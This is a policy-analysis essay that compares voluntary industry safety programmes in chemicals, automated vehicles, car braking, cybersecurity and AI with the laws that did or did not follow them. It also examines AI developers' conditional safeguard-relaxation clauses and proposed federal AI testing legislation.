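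Investors have not always expected companies to profit from joining voluntary programmes. When companies announced they were joining Climate Leaders, an EPA programme on greenhouse gases, their share prices fell. The fall was larger at fast-growing companies and at those with weak corporate governance, where managers have more freedom in spending shareholders' money. Share prices of other firms in the same industries did not change significantly, so investors apparently did not expect one company's commitment to benefit its competitors.

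Regulators can take back some of what a holdout saves, as Innes and Sam found when they compared enforcement inside and outside 33/50.

### Who benefits from an industry's good name

Barnett and King used share prices to measure how much chemical firms suffered from each other's accidents. They found 92 accidents between 1980 and 2000 that injured or killed someone, leaving out the 1984 disaster at Bhopal because it was so extreme. For each accident, they took other firms with chemical operations, 735 in all, and compared the change in their share prices over five days with the change they would have expected without the accident.

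| Period | Average loss to other firms in the same line of business |
|---|---|
| 1980 to 1984, before Bhopal | About 0.3% |
| 1985 to 1989, between Bhopal and Responsible Care | About 1.1% |
| 1990 to 2000, under Responsible Care | Negligible |

For a firm worth $10 billion, a 1.1 per cent fall after a competitor's accident in the late 1980s meant a loss of $110 million. That percentage was almost as large as the average loss for the firm responsible, which was about 1.4 per cent of its share value per accident over the whole period.

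Under Responsible Care, the industry's voluntary code, accidents at participants' plants did less harm to other firms' share prices. After allowing for this effect, Barnett and King found no significant evidence that the code helped the industry in any other way. Participants were no better protected from other firms' accidents than holdouts were.

Barnett and King suggest that the code worked by informing people. Participants held thousands of plant tours and helped each other respond to emergencies, so an accident may have shocked investors and neighbours less. A code can inform people without making plants cleaner, which would explain how Responsible Care protected share prices without reducing pollution.

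The study has no comparison industry, and only about 4 per cent of its observations come from before Bhopal, so the 0.3 per cent figure is the least certain. Memories of Bhopal may also have faded in the 1990s, but Barnett and King tested for a gradual decline since the disaster and found no significant one. Stricter laws could also have reassured investors, but it is less clear why they would have done so mainly for accidents at participants' plants.

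Lenox (2006), in *The Role of Private Decentralized Institutions in Sustaining Industry Self-Regulation*, used ten years of data on the chemical industry to compare two explanations for why firms kept the code going when others could benefit for free. Participants might get a benefit that holdouts did not, or they might join to preserve something that benefited everyone. The evidence fitted the second explanation. Most firms gained financially from the code, and holdouts gained considerably more than participants.

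Some participants may still have done better by staying. A large chemical firm, like the six members in the example of ten identical firms, could reasonably have stayed for fear that the code would fail without it. Barnett and King found that firms whose unmeasured traits made them likely to join also tended to lose more from other firms' accidents, so they had the most to lose if the code collapsed.

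### Eight companies give up PFOA

PFOA is an industrial chemical used mainly to make fluoropolymers such as the non-stick coating PTFE. It does not break down in the environment, and by the early 2000s it was in the blood of the general American population. In January 2006 the EPA launched the voluntary PFOA Stewardship Program to end its use.

According to EPA's *Fact Sheet*, the agency invited eight companies, Arkema, Asahi, Ciba (later part of BASF), Clariant, Daikin, DuPont, 3M with its subsidiary Dyneon, and Solvay Solexis. It asked them to meet two goals, covering PFOA, chemicals that can turn into it and related chemicals with longer carbon chains:

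- By 2010, cut both factory emissions and the amounts in products by 95 per cent from their level in 2000.
- By 2015, work towards eliminating these chemicals from emissions and products.

All eight had accepted by 1 March 2006. The goals applied to their operations worldwide, and each company reported its progress every year.

Daikin, DuPont, 3M/Dyneon and Solvay Solexis met the 2010 goal, according to ISHN's *EPA says industry is voluntarily reducing toxic chemicals*. The EPA's final results (2017) show that 3M/Dyneon met the programme's goals in 2008, BASF in 2012, Clariant in 2013 and DuPont in 2014. Arkema, Asahi, Daikin and Solvay Solexis had met them by the end of 2015. Most of the eight companies stopped making and importing the chemicals and switched to alternatives, while others left the industry.

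The companies reported these results themselves, and the EPA writes that they "state that they met" the goals. Some had no figures for 2000 and measured their cuts from another year. A high starting point would have made a 95 per cent cut easier, but it would not have helped a company reach zero. The start date also gave companies credit for cuts made before the programme began, as in 33/50. 3M had announced in 2000 that it would stop making these chemicals, so its early success is weak evidence of what the EPA's invitation achieved.

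Chinese production of PFOA and its salts tripled from about 30 tonnes in 2004 to about 90 tonnes in 2012, according to the *Risk profile on pentadecafluorooctanoic acid* (2016) from the POPs Review Committee, which advises governments on the Stockholm Convention, an international treaty on long-lasting pollutants. The committee also cites an industry body, the FluoroCouncil, as stating that companies outside the programme increased their capacity after the participants announced their withdrawal.

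The growth in China replaced only part of what the participants gave up. World production had averaged 200 to 300 tonnes a year between 1995 and 2002, so an extra 60 tonnes equals 20 to 30 per cent of the old total. The comparison is rough because it leaves out producers in India and Russia, and related chemicals that break down into PFOA. The committee still expected that total production had fallen significantly. Emissions may have fallen less. Worldwide emissions of the wider chemical family fell after 2002 but rose again by 2012, as production moved from North America, Europe and Japan to Asia.

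It is also uncertain how much of the Chinese growth the programme caused. In *Highly Resolved Life Cycle Emissions of Per- and Polyfluoroalkyl Substances (PFAS)*, Song, Mei and colleagues (2026) describe China's rapid expansion in the 2000s as a response to phase-outs elsewhere. *Global Disparities in the Regulation of PFASs* reports only that production rose in Asia while the large Western manufacturers were withdrawing. The Chinese figures start two years before the programme did, and 3M had begun withdrawing even earlier. Growing demand from China's own factories could also have raised production. A better test would compare PFOA with a similar chemical that the eight companies kept making.

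The EPA had not invited the Chinese producers, so they were not strictly holdouts. Their experience still shows how outsiders can gain when participants withdraw a product that customers want. How much they gained is unknown, because production figures in tonnes don't measure profit.

The opportunity did not last. China restricted new PFOA plants in 2011, and Song and colleagues estimate that Chinese emissions of PFOA and a related chemical, PFOS, peaked around 2010. They credit both the Stockholm Convention and Chinese rules for the later decline. Chinese rules more likely caused any early fall in PFOA, because the convention added PFOS in 2009 but did not add PFOA until 2019.

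The participants still had products to sell, since companies had developed more than 150 replacement chemicals by the time of the interim results. The EPA also required anyone planning certain new uses of the old chemicals to give it 90 days' notice, which made it harder for a competitor to bring them back to the American market. Imported goods could still contain PFOA.

A firm that joins a testing programme usually keeps selling its product, so holdouts should win fewer customers than the Chinese producers may have. Holdouts could win more if the tests lead participants to restrict what their products do. For instance, an AI developer that adds safeguards after a test may lose users who want a model that refuses fewer requests.

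### What nobody has measured in AI

No published study appears to examine whether AI companies profit from refusing outside tests. Such a study would need to measure at least the delay that testing causes, the sales that depend on testing, and how a company's market share changes after it refuses.

The 30 days in the American testing order of June 2026 are a limit, not a measure of how long testing delays a release. The gap of about ten days between the restricted and general releases of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models is not a good estimate of that delay either, because the restriction came from a government request, not from the time a test needed.

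Outside testing delays a release only by the days it adds to a company's own checks. If a company needs 25 days for its internal tests, government testers who work alongside it for 20 of those days add no delay, but they add 20 days if they start only when the company has finished. Developers could show how much delay outside testing caused by publishing the dates on which their own checks ended, testers received the model, testers finished and the public got access.

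Large customers can require a safety test in a contract, just as they can require makers of connected devices to have a policy on reporting flaws. There is no public count of how many buyers of AI models do this. A useful count would separate contracts that require an outside safety test of the model from those that cover only the supplier's data security. It would also record whether a supplier without a test lost the contract or only had to answer more questions.

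**Market share.** Comparing Meta's market share before and after it refused the EU code in July 2025 would be misleading as a measure of the refusal's effect. Over the following year or so, Meta kept the weights of its new leading models private and spent heavily on infrastructure, while its competitors released better models. Any of these could have changed its share by more than the refusal did.

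Comparing Europe with the rest of the world would remove some of these influences. If Meta's share fell from 10 to 8 per cent in Europe and from 10 to 9 per cent elsewhere, the refusal might explain only one point of the two-point fall in Europe. Even that would be doubtful, because European regulators were also in dispute with Meta over rival assistants' access to WhatsApp, which could affect its share in Europe alone.

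Share prices would not help much either in judging whether Meta gained by refusing the code. If refusing saved a company worth $1.5 trillion $150 million, its shares should rise by 0.01 per cent. Shares can easily move a hundred times that much in a day for unrelated reasons. Barnett and King could detect small effects because they had more than 30,000 observations of how a firm's shares moved after an accident, whereas Meta's refusal is a single event.

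### Safeguards that depend on a rival

Some AI developers have written into their safety policies that they may respond to a less careful competitor by relaxing their own safeguards. OpenAI included such a clause in the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, which sets out how it handles dangerous capabilities. If another developer releases a model with such capabilities and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. It must first meet four conditions:

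1. It has rigorously confirmed that the other developer has done this.
2. It judges that the change would not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm.
3. It publicly acknowledges the change.
4. It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 had a similar clause, which could apply even before a competitor released its model. If another developer had passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, or was about to, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards because it would be adding little to the risk. It would then acknowledge the overall level of risk and urge the US government to regulate. Companies revise these policies often, and by mid-2026 some developers had also made a promise to pause conditional on what their competitors did.

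The case for these clauses is that a safeguard prevents less harm once a dangerous alternative is available. Suppose a competitor's unprotected model creates a 5 per cent chance of disaster each year, and a careful developer would raise this to 5.2 per cent by relaxing its safeguards. Keeping them avoids only 0.2 percentage points of risk. If the safeguards also drive customers to the competitor, the careful developer loses income and influence, and more people use the less safe model.

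A clause might also deter the competitor, much as a rival's expected response can in Fudenberg and Koh's model. A developer gains less from lowering its standards if it knows others will match them. Publishing the policy in advance is also more honest than promising never to relax a safeguard and then relaxing it under pressure.

Critics can object that the least careful developer sets the standard for everyone. OpenAI's fourth condition, that its safeguards stay more protective than the competitor's, may limit this only slightly. If safeguards were scored from 0 to 100 and a competitor scored 20, OpenAI could in principle drop from 80 to 21 and still meet that condition. The second condition would have to prevent such a drop, and OpenAI itself judges whether it has met the second condition.

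Small increases in risk can also add up. If five developers each decide that another 0.2 percentage points is too little to matter, together they add a full point. A developer that considers only its own contribution could find each of these increases acceptable. The total increase may be hard to reverse if the models have open weights.

A developer could also wrongly conclude that a competitor has weakened its safeguards, and relax its own in response. It can test the competitor's public model but can't see all the safeguards behind it, such as monitoring for misuse. An outside tester with access to both models would be better placed than either company to judge whether the competitor's safeguards are weaker and how much risk relaxing the developer's own would add.

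## What turned voluntary programmes into law, and what did not

If a developer may weaken its safeguards because a competitor has none, it has a reason to want a law that binds both. When Anthropic endorsed California's AI safety bill, SB 53, in September 2025, it warned that competition could push developers to cut back their safety and disclosure work if the law did not require it.

A request like this from participants is one of five things that might turn a voluntary regime into law. The other four are an agency already having the power to compel firms, many firms staying out, an accident creating public pressure, and another country or state acting first and showing that a law is workable.

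### Chemicals

The EPA could order tests under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 if its voluntary chemical programmes fell short, but this power was hard to use. The agency had to write a regulation and show either that a chemical might pose an unreasonable risk, or that companies made a lot of it and many people or much of the environment came into contact with it, so it needed some data on a chemical before it could require more. The EPA issued its first test rule for chemicals without a sponsor in the High Production Volume Challenge in 2006, eight years after the Challenge began, and two more in 2011.

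Congress rewrote the act in June 2016. The EPA can now order tests without first writing a regulation, and it has deadlines for evaluating the risks of existing chemicals. The reform came after the EU began requiring companies to register chemicals with safety data in 2007 and several American states restricted individual substances, such as bisphenol A in baby bottles. No particular accident prompted it, and holdouts were not the main problem, since most eligible chemicals in the Challenge had sponsors.

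The American Chemistry Council, the industry's main association, supported reform, partly because it preferred one national system to a growing number of state laws. The new act gave it some of what it wanted by generally barring states from imposing new restrictions on a chemical while the EPA is evaluating it as a high priority.

The nanomaterials programme of 2008, which most of the companies approached did not join, led to a compulsory rule in January 2017. The rule required companies that make or process nanoscale materials to tell the EPA once what they already knew about production, uses, exposure and health effects. It did not require new tests, which few companies had agreed to under the voluntary programme. France had required yearly declarations since 2013.

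The EPA had the same legal power in the children's chemical programme but did not use it when sponsors refused further tests.

### Crash reports from automated cars

In June 2021 NHTSA ordered companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving. It used its existing powers to investigate defects, so it did not need a new law from Congress. California had required companies testing self-driving cars to report collisions since 2014.

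The order covers Level 2 driver assistance as well as self-driving systems. It therefore applies to Tesla customers' cars, even though Tesla's Level 2 label put them outside the voluntary self-assessment programme. The self-assessments are still voluntary.

NHTSA has since eased several of the order's basic requirements but kept them in place. Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles* notes that some people had expected the new administration to repeal the order in 2025. Companies now have five days to report instead of one, according to Mondaq's *DOT and NHTSA announce autonomous vehicle framework*. A company also no longer has to report an incident that another company has already reported, according to FleetOwner's *NHTSA loosens autonomous vehicle regulations* (2025).

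The order was due to expire in April 2026, and NHTSA had planned to propose a permanent rule in November 2025, according to Mondaq's *NHTSA to propose rule codifying crash reporting requirements*. In May 2026 the agency was asking the White House to reinstate its permission to collect the reports for three years, according to Truck Driver News' *Automated vehicles face new crash reporting review*. An agency can create a duty quickly by order, but a later administration can weaken it without asking Congress.

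An agency with legal powers to fall back on may also deny that it can use them. Fisher (2023) reports in *NHTSA cannot require AV TEST Initiative participation, agency claims* that when NHTSA refused to make its AV TEST map compulsory, the truck drivers' association cited the crash-reporting order as proof that the agency could demand safety data when it wanted to.

Stricter rules for self-driving vehicles may follow. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reported in July that the administration was developing requirements for how the vehicles behave on the road. The SELF DRIVE Act of 2026, a House bill, would require developers to prepare a safety case. NHTSA's abandoned AV STEP programme would have asked volunteers for one. The Stay in Your Lane Act, a Senate bill from 2025, would make manufacturers define where their automated systems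 can operate safely and keep them there.

### A pledge that carmakers kept

In March 2016, 20 carmakers promised to make automatic emergency braking standard on nearly all new cars by September 2022. The system brakes when a crash is imminent and the driver has not reacted. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) and NHTSA negotiated the pledge, and the signers accounted for more than 99 per cent of the American market, according to IIHS (2016).

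By August 2020 ten companies had fitted automatic emergency braking to more than 95 per cent of their new vehicles, but five had fitted it to less than half, according to IIHS's *10 automakers fulfill automatic emergency braking pledge ahead of schedule* (2020). General Motors then rose from 73 to 98 per cent in the final year, and Porsche from 70 to 96. All 20 companies had met the 95 per cent target by August 2023, according to IIHS's *Automakers fulfill autobrake pledge for light-duty vehicles* (2023), which relied on the companies' own figures.

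The record is weaker for heavy pickups and vans. The original pledge was to fit the system to virtually all trucks between 8,501 and 10,000 pounds by September 2025. But by 2023 IIHS was describing the target as 95 per cent of a company's whole output, including lighter vehicles. General Motors already met that target, although only 6 per cent of its heavier vehicles had the system.

The pledge also set a low standard for braking. A system qualified if it slowed the car by 10 mph in a test at either 12 or 25 mph, so a car could pass the 25 mph test and still hit the obstacle at 15 mph. A system could also qualify by slowing the car by just 5 mph in both tests. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* explains why the agency made a rule anyway. The agency found that the great majority of deaths and injuries happen above 25 mph,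 and the pledge did not cover pedestrians.

The rule, issued in 2024, is far stricter. Braking systems must work at up to 90 mph and prevent any collision with cars or pedestrians in a series of tests, some of them in the dark. NHTSA estimated the rule would save at least 362 lives a year.

Congress ordered the rule in November 2021, almost two years before the pledge's final results, so it was not a response to how the pledge turned out. A bill from 2020 had already contained the requirement, according to Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026). The EU had decided in 2019 to make automatic braking compulsory. The pledge may have delayed an American rule, since NHTSA turned down a petition for one in January 2017, citing the progress it was already making by other means. If so, the pledge held off regulation for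 only a few years, even though the participants did what they had promised.

The rule is not yet binding on new cars, and major carmakers have until September 2029 to comply. On 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed to move that deadline to September 2031 and to give small manufacturers until September 2032. The public has 60 days from the proposal's publication to comment, and the 2029 deadline stands unless NHTSA makes the proposal final.

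NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, said that automatic emergency braking "has not progressed as much as expected". NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* reports that 2025 models still had trouble avoiding collisions at high speed and in poor light in early tests. In 2024 the agency had justified the rule partly on the grounds that many 2019 and 2020 models could repeatedly avoid collisions in its tests. Both findings may be true, since many models can pass some tests without every model passing all of them.

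Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, an alliance of safety groups and insurers, called the delay unnecessary and noted that 90 per cent of new cars already have some form of automatic braking. That figure is weak support for the 2029 date, since it includes systems of any quality and the rule exists because many of them are not good enough.

### Cybersecurity

Britain published a code of practice for connected devices in October 2018, two years after criminals had used the Mirai software to hijack huge numbers of cameras and routers, many of them with default passwords. The code had 13 guidelines. A statute passed in 2022 and in force since 29 April 2024 set legal requirements in three of the areas they covered. Manufacturers may not use universal default passwords, must publish a way to report flaws, and must state how long they will supply security updates. The maximum fine is £10 million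 or 4 per cent of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. California has required reasonable security in connected devices since 2020.

In July 2023, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) replaced voluntary guidance for listed companies with a rule requiring them to disclose a cyberattack within four business days of deciding that it was material. The rule shortened the wait after that decision. It also barred managers from delaying the decision unreasonably but otherwise left it to them, and this is the stage at which a company can most easily hide an attack.

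Past incidents had a clearer role in Congress's 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks to CISA, the American cybersecurity agency. SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026) links the law to the SolarWinds attack, in which spies hid malicious code in software updates, and to the Colonial Pipeline attack, which shut down a major fuel pipeline. Operators of critical infrastructure will have to report serious incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24.

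That duty has not yet taken effect. CISA missed a legal deadline of October 2025 to finish the rule and sent it to the White House on 1 October 2026. The rule was still under review on 10 November, according to *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026). Many companies and other commenters had asked for a narrower scope and a lighter burden. More than four years after Congress acted, only federal civilian agencies have to report to CISA, and companies still do so voluntarily.

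The EU has moved faster. Since 11 September 2026, its Cyber Resilience Act has required makers of connected products to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw, and to send a fuller report within 72 hours. Most of its other duties, including those on secure design, begin in December 2027. The act covers products sold in the EU wherever they are made, so an American company that never signed CISA's Secure by Design pledge may now have to report exploited flaws in Europe.

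### Artificial intelligence

The EU's AI Act reverses the usual order, in which voluntary programmes come before law. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, before any of the major AI safety pledges, and the voluntary code of practice came later as a way to comply with it. The Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents.

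In the United States, the states acted first. California's SB 53, which has applied since January 2026, requires large developers of frontier models to publish a safety framework, as the signers in Seoul had promised to do. They must also publish a report when they release a new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. The law does not require outside tests. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which would have required outside audits. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect in January 2027, is similar to SB 53 but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident.

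On 29 September 2026, the day six companies signed the White House accord, Senator Mark Warner asked the Senate to pass a bill that would make testing compulsory. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) describes its main terms:

- An AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department would set enforceable technical standards.
- Developers of frontier models would give the board access at least 45 days before release. The voluntary order of June 2026 allows for up to 30 days.
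- They would report safety incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if there was an imminent threat to national security.

Warner had asked for unanimous consent, a procedure that lets a single senator stop a bill. Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, objected. The Senate did not vote, so the outcome is little indication of how many senators supported the bill.

Cruz said he was working on a different bill with senators from both parties. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reported that negotiators were considering a "duty of care", under which the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. Those talks had stalled by late September (Everett and Gold, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026).

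The White House has also considered stronger oversight. In August, Mark Zuckerberg raised concerns about a proposed national AI regulator in a call with President Trump, according to a Politico report cited in *Washington's two AI regulator options are both industry-run* (Constantin, 2026). The two options left by early September were a body funded by the companies it would oversee, like the one that supervises American stockbrokers, and a voluntary ratings scheme like Hollywood's. Constantin sees a pattern of binding proposals becoming voluntary after companies contact officials. The order of events fits that account, but the administration already opposed much AI regulation and might have reached the same position without the calls.

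### The arguments for and against binding rules

The main argument for a law is that a voluntary regime covers only what companies agree to. Twenty organisations made this case to Senate leaders in a letter published by ARI (2026), a group that campaigns for AI regulation. They asked for compulsory independent audits and binding standards set by the government. Senator Brian Schatz, who co-sponsored Warner's bill, doubted that companies preparing for huge stock-market flotations would put safety ahead of shareholders' profits.

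Experience with cars supports part of this argument. When NHTSA only recommended electronic stability control and reversing cameras in its consumer ratings, about 70 per cent of vehicles had them. Those features mostly appeal to the car's buyer or the buyer's family. NHTSA doubted that automatic braking for pedestrians would spread as quickly, because it protects people who did not buy the car. Similarly, many of the possible victims of a dangerous AI model are not its customers.

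Opponents of binding rules can argue that voluntary pledges take effect sooner. In 2016 NHTSA estimated that the braking pledge would work three years faster than a regulation. The actual gap is larger, since carmakers fulfilled the pledge for light vehicles in 2023 and the rule will not apply until at least 2029. This comparison overstates the pledge's advantage, because the rule requires much better brakes and the pledge may have delayed it. Still, if NHTSA had refused the pledge and waited for a rule, many cars would have gone without even basic automatic braking for years.

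A rule can also require the wrong thing. AI models change faster than cars, and a test written into law could be out of date before it took effect. Warner's bill would partly avoid this by letting a board set the standards, but Cruz said the bill gave the board and the Commerce Department too much power, and that he wanted a role for independent judges. He also described AI as a race with China, which makes any delay before release look more harmful. Warner's supporters could answer that a 45-day delay is minor compared with the harm a release might do, though neither side has published an estimate of the harm from a delay or from a release.

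### Whether federal law should override the states

Cruz also wants federal standards to deal with what he called the "burgeoning patchwork of state laws". A company that wants federal preemption may be willing to accept a single federal law in place of many state ones.

A 2026 House draft by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan would override state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A Senate draft from the same year would give the government power to block unsafe models but would also override state AI laws, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

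A single set of rules would save companies money and spare them contradictory duties, though different state laws don't always conflict. For example, a developer could meet both California's and New York's reporting deadlines by reporting every incident to both states within 72 hours. Complying with both laws would be expensive mainly if the states defined an incident differently or required different documents.

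The organisations that wrote to the Senate want a federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed. They fear that Congress will replace strong state laws with a weaker national one. Developers could also face neither state nor federal rules for years if a federal law overrode state rules immediately but its own requirements depended on an agency writing regulations. CISA has already spent more than four years on its incident-reporting rule, longer than the three-year override in the House draft.

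The chemical industry's 2016 bargain could be a model for a compromise. It required states to hold off on regulating a chemical only while the EPA was evaluating it or after the agency had reached a decision. A federal AI law could similarly leave a state's rule in place until a federal rule on the same subject was in force.

### The cases compared

The table includes both voluntary programmes that became law and those that collapsed with no law to replace them. "None known" means there is no clear public record of participants asking for a law to bind others.

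| Voluntary regime | What followed | Backstop | Who stayed out | Accident beforehand | Others acted first | Participants asked for a law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High Production Volume Challenge, 1998 | Test rules, 2006 and 2011; new statute, 2016 | Yes, but slow | 12% of chemicals in 2007 | No | EU and US states, before the 2016 statute | Yes, for the 2016 statute |
| US nanomaterials programme, 2008 | Reporting rule, 2017 | Yes | Most companies approached | No | France | None known |
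| Self-driving self-assessments, 2017 | Crash-reporting order, 2021; assessments still voluntary | Yes | About half of developers | Several crashes | California | None known |
| Automatic-braking pledge, 2016 | Rule issued 2024, not yet in force for new cars | Yes | Under 1% of the market | No | EU | None known |
| UK device code, 2018 | Statute in force 2024 | No | About 75% lacked a flaw-reporting policy | Mirai attacks | California | None known |
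| SEC guidance, 2011 | Disclosure rule, 2023 | Yes | Unknown | Several attacks | US states, on notifying customers | None known |
| Reporting attacks to CISA | Statute, 2022; rule still pending | No | Unknown | SolarWinds and Colonial Pipeline | EU | None known |
| European device-security standard, 2020 | Cyber Resilience Act; reporting since September 2026 | No | Unknown | Several attacks | UK | None known |
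| None; the law came first | EU AI Act, 2024 | – | – | No | No | – |
| White House and Seoul AI pledges, 2023–24 | California and New York laws, 2025 | No | Few large American developers | No | EU | Anthropic, in California |
| US AI testing agreements, since 2024 | Still voluntary; Senate bill blocked, 2026 | Partial | Meta, with no announced agreement | Hacking incidents in 2026 | EU | None known |
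| Children's chemical programme, 2000 | Collapsed | Yes, unused | 3 of 23 chemicals; later, all further tests | No | EU | None known |
| EPA's Project XL and Performance Track | Collapsed | No, for goals beyond the law | Nearly all facilities | No | No | None known |
| AV STEP, proposed 2025 | Withdrawn before it began | Yes | Never opened | Several crashes | California | None known |

Almost every voluntary programme that became law did so after another jurisdiction had passed a similar law. This is a weak predictor, because with so many countries and American states, one of them has usually acted first. Laws elsewhere also preceded two of the collapses. A law elsewhere probably matters most when it affects the same companies, as the EU's chemical rules affected American exporters.

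A regulator's existing power to compel firms affects how a voluntary programme becomes mandatory, but it does not separate the successes from the failures either. NHTSA could order crash reports by itself, whereas Britain needed a new statute for connected devices. The EPA had the power to compel firms in the children's programme but did not use it.

Some voluntary programmes became law when most firms had stayed out, and others when almost all had joined. The braking pledge had nearly full participation but still led to a rule, because the firms' commitments were too weak. A regulator that tracks only how many firms sign could miss this problem.

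Participants in voluntary programmes rarely asked for a law to bind holdouts. Among the older cases, the American Chemistry Council came closest, but it was at least as interested in limiting state laws. Such requests may be rare because a programme that satisfies the public could let its participants avoid a law altogether. In experiments, voluntary programmes have reduced support for regulation.

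The more consistent pattern is that most of the new laws made the cheaper parts of a voluntary regime mandatory, especially reporting and publication, but didn't require new tests. The nanomaterials rule required existing information, NHTSA's order required crash reports, and SB 53 required a published framework. The braking rule, the EPA's test rules and the EU's AI Act are exceptions. A voluntary programme can therefore become law without anyone outside the company testing the product.

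About half of the voluntary regimes that led to new legal duties did so after an accident, but the table probably overstates the importance of accidents, because laws that follow disasters get much more attention from historians than other laws do. Suppose that 100 voluntary regimes exist, that 20 suffer a serious accident, and that a quarter of each group becomes law. Five laws then follow an accident and 20 do not. If historians write about all of the first five but only five of the other 20, half of the laws they cover will have followed an accident, even though accidents made no difference to the chance of a law.

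Accidents that produced no law are also easy to forget. After Elaine Herzberg's death in 2018, federal investigators recommended compulsory self-assessments for self-driving cars, but her death did not lead to them.
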